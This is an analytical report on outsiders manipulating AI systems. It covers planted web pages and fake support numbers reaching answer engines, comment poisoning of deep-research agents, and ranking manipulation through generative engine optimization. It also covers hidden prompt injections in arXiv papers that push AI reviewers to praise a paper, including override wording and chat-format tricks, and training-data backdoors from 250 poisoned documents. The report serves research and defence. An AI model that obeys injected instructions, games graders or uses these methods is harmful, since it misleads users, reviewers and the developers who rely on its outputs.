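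Relying on web pages can be a sound policy for an engine in general and still produce a wrong answer every time someone asks about a void. In the previous section's acceptance rule, p may be low on average across all questions but close to 1 for a question about a void. The engine would need to estimate p separately for each question, and a question that only one page covers provides little evidence for an estimate.

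Voids can also open where reliable pages used to be. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing company Next absorbed it, leaving the brand without an official website. People kept searching for its bags. According to TechSpot's *PSA*, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to cloned shops, which took orders and payment details but delivered nothing. Ask Silver connected the scam to the missing website. But it also found clones of the furnishings retailer Dunelm, which still has an official site, in ChatGPT's results, so a void cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI removed the fraudulent sites from ChatGPT's search index.

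Researchers can create a void by inventing a term. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, which tested ten Chinese and English answer engines, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Doubao. They wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a widely discussed topic. Before publishing, they checked that none of the engines could give a substantive answer about the inventions. They also put distinctive names, phrases or figures in the articles so that they could trace any later appearance in an answer to their own text. They published one article on each topic on each of nine publishing platforms, 27 in total, and questioned the engines daily for a week.

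| Topic | Engines citing the articles within seven days | Answers citing them, after the first citation | Answers repeating a marker, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages exclude engines that never cited the articles and, for the other engines, the days before their first citation. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5 per cent cited a planted article and 7.5 per cent repeated a marker. An engine can therefore link to a page without adopting its claims, and the product's results are an especially clear example.

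The opinion faced competition from existing pages, but nobody else had written about the product. The type of question may explain the product's weak result. Liu and colleagues asked about the concept by name, starting with its definition, but they asked whether the product suited a purpose, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it. Pages about real products can help answer those questions. The three topics differed in too many ways for the experiment to show whether this explanation is right.

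Planted topics succeeded more often in a second experiment. Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including products, foods and places, and published one post about each on three platforms that the engines often cited. Nine of the ten topics produced a citation or a marker in at least one engine within a week. Between zero and eight engines cited each topic, with a median of five, and 28.8 per cent of all 2,100 answers repeated a marker. All ten topics were new to the web, so the experiment provides good evidence about voids but little about questions on which established sites compete.

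Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin took three to five days. On day 11 the researchers deleted all their articles. Doubao was still citing the deleted text when they stopped checking four days later, probably because it used stored copies.

### Borrowing the standing of a familiar site

Most publishers have to compete with existing answers to a question, but they can choose where to post. Liu and colleagues asked each of the ten engines the same set of questions and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites supplied 20.5 per cent of citations on DeepSeek and 70.8 per cent on Wenxin. Between six and ten of each engine's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites, and 15 had low or moderate barriers to both.

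To test whether the choice of site mattered, they wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places. They put one article in each pair on a platform that the engines often cited and the other on a platform they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first. The most successful of the other platforms needed 20 posts before anything appeared, and a self-hosted WordPress site had no citations within a week even after 40 posts.

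Germain's success on his personal website shows that a planted page doesn't always need to be on a site that the engines often cite. The two tests cannot show why he did better, because their topics, sites and possibly engine settings differed. His single success also cannot show how often other people's pages fail.

An outsider may not need a page of their own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies what happens when someone adds a comment to a page that an AI system already uses. Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with sources. They might seem hard to fool because they consult many pages and an attacker cannot know in advance what they will search for.

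But the searches often lead back to the same pages. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages written by users, mostly on Reddit, made up 17 to 23 per cent of the addresses retrieved. The researchers also calculated each page's recurrence, the share of questions on a topic for which the system retrieved it. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products. A comment on a page with high recurrence can reach many people who phrase their questions differently.

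Zhang and colleagues tested this without posting anything false on the web. Their software intercepted the search results and inserted about 13 words into the short extract from one page. The added words recommended an invented product, business or service. For each topic and system, they chose the user-written page that had come up most often. The addition had an effect only if the search returned that page.

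| System | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports naming the invention when it came up | Reports naming it in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38 to 51 per cent, which leaves out runs in which the altered page never came up. The figure of 22 to 37 per cent, which includes those runs, is more useful to someone deciding whether to attack or a company estimating its exposure.

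Planted words influenced reports even when they were a small part of the retrieved text. When the systems received whole Reddit discussions, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them, those words made up 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of the retrieved text, yet 18 to 31 per cent of all reports named the invention. The effect also varied by subject: when the altered extract came up, the systems named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models are more sceptical about an unknown currency.

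Moderators of an online community about medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks after an early version of the study became public. In response, Zhang and colleagues used Co-STORM to simulate one on 460 questions about supplements. The altered text came up for 99 questions, and 46 reports, or 10 per cent of the total, named a compound that does not exist. This rate is well below those in the table because the questions were more varied, so any one page came up less often.

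These experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, and could not show how long a planted comment would survive moderation. Commercial systems may also differ a good deal. For the same 176 questions, 12.1 per cent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research led to user-written pages, compared with 0.4 per cent (three of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers did not attack either system, because that would have meant publishing false material. Even a system that rarely cites user-written pages may retrieve and use them without citing them.

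An engine could refuse all user-written pages, much as a bird could abandon every nest that might contain a cuckoo's egg. When Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from using eight sites that host such pages, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score may not reflect what readers lose, such as first-hand experience from people who have cancelled a contract or used a product.

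### False customer-service numbers

Scammers have long published false customer-service numbers for people to find through search engines. Telephone numbers suit answer engines particularly well because they are short and easy to extract, the digits don't show who will answer, and the user is often ready to call at once. *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*, by Jacobs, describes how the Las Vegas estate agent Alex Rivlin got a false number from Google's AI Overviews when he tried to book a shuttle for a cruise. Fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card within a day.

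In December 2025 the security company Aurascape (2025) reported what it believed was the first real campaign to plant false phone numbers systematically for AI systems to pick up. The scammers had placed false airline numbers on compromised government and university sites, on WordPress blogs, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the applications that could present the numbers as answers.

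The Dark Sourcery campaign, which came to light in September 2026, used similar methods on what seems to be a larger scale. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports that the security firm Vigilance Security found at least 374 affected companies, including Delta Air Lines, Lufthansa, JP Morgan Chase and Airbnb. The attackers used posts, PDF files, reviews and imitation support pages to spread false telephone numbers, email addresses and login pages, including a false support number for HP printers. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages and called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details.

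The calls are strong evidence that some of these numbers lead to scammers. The figure of 374 is the security firm's own count of companies affected, and it doesn't measure how often a chatbot gave out a false number or how many people called one. Kurir and IlSoftware.it both report that the campaign's full extent is unknown.

Some of these questions may be data voids even though airlines and banks publish their own contact details. For example, an airline might have no page that gives a number for correcting the name on a ticket, and a planted page could match that request better than the airline's general contact page.

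Repetition may help as well. When a university site, a forum and a review all give the same number, they look like three independent sources, although one scammer may have written all three. Ariel Simon, Vigilance's vice-president for research, said that combining authoritative sites with forums and reviews made the manipulation more effective. Liu and colleagues have some evidence on the effect of publishing more articles, though only from one publishing platform. They published between one and 20 articles on each of six invented topics. The topic with one article received 24 citations and the topic with 20 received 128, about a fivefold increase for 20 times as many articles. Each topic had a different number of articles, so differences between the topics may explain part of the increase.

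### How much wording can do after selection

Once a page is among the candidates, its wording can have a very large effect. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CORE on ProductBench, a collection they built from Amazon's search results. It covers 15 categories of 200 products each and lists the ten items that Amazon's search returned for each product. They took the last item on each list, added text to its description and asked a language model to rank all ten.

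One version of CORE writes the extra text by trial and error. A model drafts an argument for the item, the researchers add it to the description, and the model under test ranks the list. Another model compares the result with the desired ranking and revises the draft. The cycle repeats until the two rankings are similar enough or the attempts run out. The text can be a reasoned comparison or a customer review describing a purchase. Another version searches for an effective string of characters, using an open model as a stand-in for the target.

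With the best version for each case, CORE moved the last product in the list to first place in 80.3 per cent of trials on average, and into the top five in 91.4 per cent. Without added text, the last product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the products in the order they received them. The tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced.

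The 80 per cent figure covers only the second factor in the formula, because every edited description went straight to the model. On the open web, the page would first have to reach the list. The trial-and-error version also used quick feedback from the target model. A publisher can question a public chatbot too, but has to wait after each edit for the engine to collect the page again, which took from one day to more than five days in Liu and colleagues' tests.

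Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods under the same conditions. They used 729 target items, four language models as rankers and one ranking prompt, meaning the instructions that tell the model how to rank. Because such models favour certain positions in a list, the researchers shuffled each list ten times and took the item's median rank. If r_b and r_a are the ranks before and after the edit in a list of L items, the gain is

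(r_b − r_a) / (L − 1),

so an item that moves from last place to first scores 1.

The methods differed in what the attacker could see. Three used the inner workings of the main ranking model to calculate text that would raise an item's rank, but without access to the ranking prompt. They gained only 0.013 to 0.031. The six best methods of ordinary rewriting, which worked without using the ranker, gained 0.079 to 0.125. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.125 is just over one place. The strongest method was a search that repeatedly queried the deployed system, kept the most successful additions and developed them further. Only this method let the attacker test additions on the same prompt that the researchers later used to score it.

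Knowing how a model works inside thus helped an attacker less than being able to test edits on the system in use. This held for all four rankers, but all were fairly small or older models, and the calculated strings might do better if the attacker knew the prompt.

Nimase and colleagues also found that changing the evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain fivefold. One calculated-string method scored 0.026 when the average weighted five collections of items equally, but 0.097 when it weighted every item equally, because the method worked well on the largest collection. Wen, Liu and colleagues add that a method allowed to rewrite a whole page may beat one that can add only a short sequence simply because it can change more of the page.

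CORE's comparison with earlier methods illustrates the difficulty. Jin and colleagues found that a search method like the one that won in GEO-Bench gave inconsistent results and never matched CORE's arguments and reviews. But they developed the search method's text on a small open model before transferring it to the models being tested, whereas they developed CORE's arguments and reviews using direct feedback from those models. Such feedback helped considerably in GEO-Bench, so it may account for some of CORE's lead.

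### Honest rewriting, undisclosed promotion and falsehood

The same techniques can also serve honest purposes. A hotel that puts its opening dates under a clear heading makes its page easier for both people and answer engines to use, which can improve the answer. Rewriting becomes dishonest when it adds claims that the facts don't support. Wen, Liu and colleagues note that making a sentence sound more confident may change only its wording, but it may also turn the sentence into a stronger factual claim. Similarly, an instruction to "add statistics" is harmless only if the statistics are real.

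Undisclosed promotion may consist entirely of true statements. A chair maker can pay for favourable blog posts and forum comments that look independent, and an answer engine can then recommend the chair with no sign that the maker paid for the praise. Wen, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary search results and shops, where labels mark sponsored placements. The seller benefits from looking like the neutral adviser the user wants.

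Falsehood covers invented facts, products and contact details, including the made-up purchases a CORE-style review might describe. Wen, Zhang and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in China, recorded by an OECD monitor, in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious or poor-quality products. Germain's page and Dark Sourcery are also falsehoods, although Germain's page was a harmless demonstration.

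All three kinds of GEO occur, but the available counts do not show how common each is. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised services for gaining visibility in AI answers, at entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offered to monitor answers and to write or rewrite content. Between three and six offered to spread content across several platforms; the paper's text and table give different counts. These services could be used to promote honest articles as well as disguised advertisements.

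The researchers also paid a vendor $14 to publish posts about an invented scientific technique. The vendor published 13 within 28 minutes, and an hour after it finished, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This shows that paid false posts can change a chatbot's answer, at least when no other pages cover the topic, but one purchase can't show how often that happens. Researchers can't count paid pages from the outside either, because an answer links to a page without showing who paid for it. Liu and colleagues warn against labelling any single page as paid GEO without other evidence.

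GEO companies' own success figures have a different weakness. The companies repeatedly question live answer engines and track how often a client's name appears. Unlike experiments that hand text to a model, this covers both factors in the formula. But the name may appear more often because the engine has changed or the client has advertised elsewhere. Liu and colleagues could rule out such explanations because their markers had appeared nowhere before. A company promoting a real, well-known brand would need to compare the results with those for similar brands or pages that it left alone.

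A combined ranking of the sites that chatbots cite can mislead a client even when it is accurate. According to Zhang and colleagues, Profound, a company that sells GEO services, analysed over four billion citations and found that Reddit was the most-cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. In Liu and colleagues' much smaller set of questions, Reddit came first on Google AI, but Wikipedia came first on ChatGPT and YouTube on Perplexity. No source supplied more than 3.2 per cent of ChatGPT's citations, so a seller who paid for Reddit posts because of the combined ranking might reach few ChatGPT users.

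## Can a text win a better mark from an automated grader?

A planted web page can sway a chatbot only if a search retrieves it. An automated grader receives its text directly, so the wording gets a chance every time. A writer who wants a better mark than the work deserves can imitate features that usually accompany good work, such as length, a confident tone or the form of a reasoned argument. Alternatively, the writer can hide an instruction in the text, which succeeds only if the grader treats part of the document as an order from its operator. (A later section asks whether a command counts as mimicry at all.)

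Most of the evidence on both routes comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before a conference or journal accepts them. Some reviewers now have a chatbot do this work, and a few conferences have begun to commission their own AI reviews. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey 230 publications and institutional records on the effects of these changes.

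### Better marks for the same science

Clear writing deserves some credit because it makes a paper easier to check. Wang and colleagues therefore count a change as manipulation only if it improves the evaluation without a matching improvement in the scientific evidence. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), Yang, Sha and colleagues tested for this by holding the evidence fixed. They collected more than 500 recent machine-learning preprints and let an AI system rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion of each. The system could also rephrase the methods and analysis as long as the facts stayed the same, but it could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

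An AI reviewer assessed each paper several times under official conference guidelines. The system then picked out the recurring praise and complaints, rewrote the paper using strategies chosen from more than 20, and sent the new version back for review. It kept a version only if the reviews became more favourable overall. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. After at most eight rounds, scores had risen by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75.1 per cent of papers had gained at least one point. Keeping the best of several versions favours lucky scores, so chance may explain part of the gain.

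Reframing a paper's relation to earlier research or expanding its discussion raised the AI reviewers' scores far more than polishing sentences or tidying tables did. Highlighting strengths reliably helped, while attempts to answer criticism often backfired. Even so, the reviewers sometimes treated a limitation as resolved because the new version discussed it, although the evidence hadn't changed.

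Rewriting a paper once seems to raise its score less than revising it repeatedly with feedback. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points.

Presentation can sway AI reviewers because they are poor at checking the research behind it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment on 133 accepted papers, in which researchers made 391 edits that broke an essential link between the evidence and a claim, and 540 harmless edits for comparison. The automated reviewers' scores and comments did not differ significantly between the two groups. In another test, no model found more than 21.1 per cent of 91 errors that authors had confirmed in their own published papers. In a third study, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to AI-generated manuscripts about experiments that had never taken place.

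A polished discussion is useful evidence only if strong papers are more likely to have one than weak papers, which is the likelihood-ratio test applied earlier to animals. Once any author can generate a polished discussion in minutes, the ratio moves towards 1, and the polish is little help in judging the science, even if a grader still rewards it.

### AI judges of other models' answers

Developers also use automated graders to compare and train AI models. According to Wang and colleagues, research has found that an answer's style, confidence, citations and position can affect these graders' verdicts. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, summarise an audit of an AI system that reviews papers. The audit lists similar weaknesses, including a bias towards long texts and deference to authority.

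A writer who can see an automated judge's scores can also use them to search for text that scores higher, by adding a phrase, keeping it if the score rises, and trying again. Wang and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which such searches produced text that raised the judge's scores without a corresponding improvement in human judgments. The same text also worked on other judges, so keeping the judge's identity secret gives only partial protection. If an added phrase raises the score whatever the question, the writer hardly needs to answer the question, and in the extreme case an answer with no content could earn a high mark. When the judge is a reward model, the model trained on its scores may learn the same trick without anyone tampering with the ratings.

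### Hidden instructions in arXiv papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers through targeted searches, one more than the newspaper had. The instructions were written in white letters on a white background or in microscopic type, so human readers would not notice them, but software that extracts the text from a file would still pick them up. Job applicants had already hidden white text in their CVs to influence automated screening.

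Ten of the 18 papers told the AI reviewer to disregard its other instructions and be positive. Three told it to recommend acceptance and listed the paper's supposed virtues, and two combined these commands. The other three outlined the whole review, with strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

Several papers used the same wording, which suggested to Lin that authors had copied it from one another. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing, and a Google Scholar search for peer-reviewed papers found nothing either. But authors could put an instruction in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly, so 18 is a minimum. The count also includes attempts whether or not they worked, and Wang and colleagues found limited evidence that manipulating AI reviews changes conferences' actual decisions.

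Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others defended it as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who used AI against the rules. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons for hiding text in a paper: to make a chatbot refuse to review it, to leave a mark in the review that proves a chatbot wrote it, and to win a favourable review.

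The defence fits the 18 papers badly. Lin points out that a real trap would contain something neutral or absurd, such as an order to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author. The instructions in these papers consistently favoured their authors. Lin still classes the practice as a questionable research practice rather than fraud, because some authors may have copied the text without much thought.

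Conferences have been stricter. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 policy of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classifies hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct. Wang and colleagues report that the conference AISTATS took the same position in 2026 on instructions that favour the author.

The rules for reviewers vary more. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46 per cent prohibited AI in peer review, 32 per cent allowed limited use and 22 per cent gave no guidance.

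### Why the tests disagree

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. GPT-5-mini gave 54 per cent of them a score in the acceptance range. The share rose to 100 per cent with a short injected instruction to be generous and fell to zero with an instruction to be harsh.

Collu and colleagues got a very different result when they tried an instruction from the arXiv preprints on GPT-4o. They used two papers that ICLR had rejected and collected five reviews of each version. One paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the other's stayed at 8. GPT-4o also still listed weaknesses in its reviews, despite the hidden instruction not to.

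A hidden instruction has to get through three steps before it can affect a mark:

P(mark changes) = P(reviewer gives the paper to an AI) × P(AI receives the hidden text) × P(AI follows it).

All the experiments assume that an AI reviews the paper. In practice, the chance of that varies a great deal. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8 per cent of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted, but some of those reviewers may only have used AI to polish their own prose, which an instruction inside the paper would not affect. At the AAAI conference, every paper has received an official AI review since the 2026 edition, although that review carries no score.

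The second factor is how the software reads the file. Keuper hid an instruction in a PDF as white text and as tiny text, then tried several tools on it. ChatGPT and two programs that extract the file's stored text all picked up the instruction. Google's Gemini website did not, and neither did a program that worked from an image of the page. A model may therefore be easy to manipulate in one application and never receive the instruction in another.

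Much of the disagreement concerns the third factor. Keuper put the instruction in the message to the model, just before the paper's converted text, where a model could reasonably take it for part of the reviewer's request. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested the same model, GPT-5-mini, under conditions that made manipulation harder. They hid an instruction to be positive inside 1,441 papers, but told the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score. The average score rose only from 6.86 to 7.21. Lin found that hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative or critical review.

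Keuper reported acceptance rates, while Zhu and colleagues reported an average score, and this difference exaggerates the contrast between their results. ICLR's scale has a borderline rejection at 5 and a borderline acceptance at 6. If half of all papers moved from 5 to 6, the acceptance rate would rise by 50 percentage points but the average score by only half a point.

High starting scores can also hide how readily a model follows instructions. Without any instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94 per cent of Keuper's papers, whereas 43 per cent of the human reviewers' scores were in the acceptance range. An instruction to be generous could therefore raise its rate by at most six points. The instruction to be harsh lowered the rate to zero, which showed how much such text could influence the model. In Collu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's scores also had little room to rise, because it already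 gave rejected papers average scores of 8 and above. But that does not explain why GPT-4o kept listing weaknesses.

Finally, the wording of the instruction matters. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took one instruction of each type from the arXiv papers and hid each one at the end of 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed every version three times. The table shows the change in the average score out of ten.

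| Hidden instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be positive | −0.11 | +0.67 | +0.05 | +1.20 | +2.38 |
| Recommend acceptance | +0.04 | +0.93 | +0.82 | +0.79 | +0.89 |
| Both commands | +1.91 | +2.80 | +0.20 | +1.46 | +3.54 |
| Outline of the review | +0.68 | +1.39 | +1.24 | +0.81 | +2.98 |

The wording in the first row, the most common in the preprints, had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. The combined commands, which Lin found in only two papers, brought DeepSeek's average to 9.86. So Collu and colleagues could be right that a typical author gained little from the trick, but authors who used slightly different text might have gained a lot.

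Asking for a specific score can also help. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini never gave a paper 10 out of 10 in ordinary reviews or when the hidden text asked only for a positive review. When the text demanded a 10, the model gave it in 30 per cent of cases. The older GPT-4o-mini did so in nearly 57 per cent.

Authors can improve the hidden instruction further by testing it on a model. Zhou and colleagues had an AI system read each review and revise the instruction, for up to three rounds. Average scores reached at least 9.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-20B, but no more than 6.99 with GPT-5. After their first attempt failed, Collu and colleagues added formatting that chatbots use internally to separate one speaker's text from another's. The new instructions generally succeeded on 26 rejected papers. The effect depended heavily on matching the formatting to the chatbot,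 but an author who did not know which chatbot the reviewer would use could include several versions.

### Do newer graders resist?

Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 12 models on 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences. They hid the simple demand for a positive review at the start of each paper, using a font that showed people harmless words while the file contained the instruction. The table shows, for seven of the models, how often the instruction raised the score of a paper that originally scored below 8 out of 10.

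| Model | Version from | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
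| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |

OpenAI's models became much more resistant between 2024 and 2026. Google's did not, and the newest model in the study was among the easiest to sway. The developer therefore seems to matter more than the release date. But most of the models in the study are small, inexpensive versions, so their developers' largest models may behave differently.

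Li and colleagues also report that the hidden text softened the criticism even in resistant models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the number of negative remarks fell in about 39 per cent of reviews. This evidence is weak, because random variation between reviews would also lower the number in a large minority of cases.

A model that resists one blunt command may still be vulnerable to other attacks. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-5 ignored the demand for a positive review but raised its average score by 1.24 points when the hidden text supplied an outline. GPT-5-mini mostly resisted the command in Li and colleagues' study, but it was one of the three reviewers that Yang and colleagues swayed with presentation alone. The comparison is uneven, since Yang and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of revision and Li and colleagues tried a single instruction. Even so, a developer can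 more easily train a model to ignore orders inside a document than to ignore good presentation, which a reviewer has some reason to value.

### Removing the instruction and checking the work

A conference can look for hidden text by extracting the words stored in a file and comparing them with the words that a second program reads from an image of the page. Any difference may reveal text that people cannot see. Gharami and colleagues describe a tool called PhantomLint that works this way. Its developers tested it on more than 3,000 documents, including all the papers from ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference. It detected many hiding techniques and raised very few false alarms, although reading every page as an image can take a lot of computation.

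Another defence is to ask the AI reviewer to look for instructions in the paper before assessing it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this greatly reduced the effect of the attacks, but it worked much less well when the attacking system also revised its text to avoid detection. Other defences for language models often have the same weakness. Gharami and colleagues summarise a study of 12 of them, in which attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The papers that proposed these defences had often reported attack success rates near zero.

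Developers can instead train an AI reviewer against hidden instructions that get stronger during training, as Wang and colleagues do with SafeReview (2026). In tests, this method preserved the ranking of papers better than training on a fixed set of attacks. It also avoided some of the excessive blocking that general-purpose detectors cause.

None of this stops an author from rewriting the discussion section to get a better mark from an AI reviewer, because the rewritten text contains no command to remove. To prevent that, the grader would have to rely less on the prose. In one controlled study that Wang and colleagues cite, giving auditors a project's code, logs and execution records raised their accuracy from 55 to 82 per cent. The code, logs and records are still proxies for sound research, but an author cannot improve them just by rewording the paper.

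### Hidden text that exposes reviewers

Conference organisers want reviewers to read the papers, but the written review they receive is only a proxy for that, since a chatbot can produce one for someone who has read nothing. Teachers facing a similar problem have hidden odd words in their assignments to see which students' essays would include them. ICML adopted this idea in 2026, as its organisers explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

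ICML had two rules for reviewers that year. Policy A banned them from using AI, while Policy B let them use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers who broke their assigned rule could have their own submissions rejected.

The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added hidden text to the PDF that told any AI reader to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

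The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the conference because the phrases appeared in more than half of the reviews each had submitted. For 398 of the 506 people, reviewing was a condition of submitting their own papers. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2 per cent of all submissions.

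Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001, so a review with the phrases is almost conclusive evidence that the reviewer used AI at some point. Their absence proves little, because the hidden text did not always work. In the organisers' trials, it worked more than 80 per cent of the time on most of the leading models. Reviewers could also remove it or reword the result, and the method was public for almost the whole review period, so the 506 reviewers who were caught were probably among the most careless users.

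ICML based its trap on work by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah (also an organiser of the conference). In their earlier laboratory test, hidden instructions to include a random citation worked in 98.6 per cent of AI-written reviews, according to Wang and colleagues. Lin gives the same percentage as the success rate of hidden instructions in general. Lin's figure appears to come from the work on catching reviewers, so it does not measure how often hidden text raises a paper's score.

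Software that judges only the finished text gives far less certain results. Wang and colleagues report that the conference NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector on 969 position papers in 2026. The detector gave 28.2 per cent of them the maximum AI score when it assessed each document as a whole. When it analysed them in passages of 100 words, it flagged 12.7 per cent with high confidence.

ICML's trap depends on the same weakness that the hidden text in the 18 preprints was meant to exploit. A chatbot that ignored all hidden text would be harder for authors to manipulate, but it would also leave out the two phrases, so a reviewer who copied its output would escape detection. For now, some models may resist an order to praise a paper but still follow a harmless-looking request to include a phrase, since that request does not conflict with the reviewer's own instructions.

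## Can outsiders distort the data and rewards that train a model?

A planted page or a hidden instruction can influence a model only while the model is reading it. Training, however, changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine what it writes. The change can affect every user of the model and remains after the text that caused it has disappeared from the web. To undo it, the developer may have to train the model again.

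Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use examples and people's ratings to teach it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Outsiders can therefore try to influence the web text or the ratings. They can also vote on public leaderboards, which rank finished models. These votes can influence models indirectly, because a developer who wants a high rank may build or choose models to win votes.

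### How many poisoned documents it takes

Early experiments on poisoning, the planting of harmful material in training data, usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

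The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers intended to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Here, the intended behaviour was writing gibberish.

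They measured gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Fluent text has a low perplexity because most of its words are fairly predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably work at any size.

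Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. This more than 20-fold drop in share did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that the trigger is in effect a data void inside the training set. Ordinary text hardly ever contains it, so adding more ordinary text does not contradict the poisoned documents.

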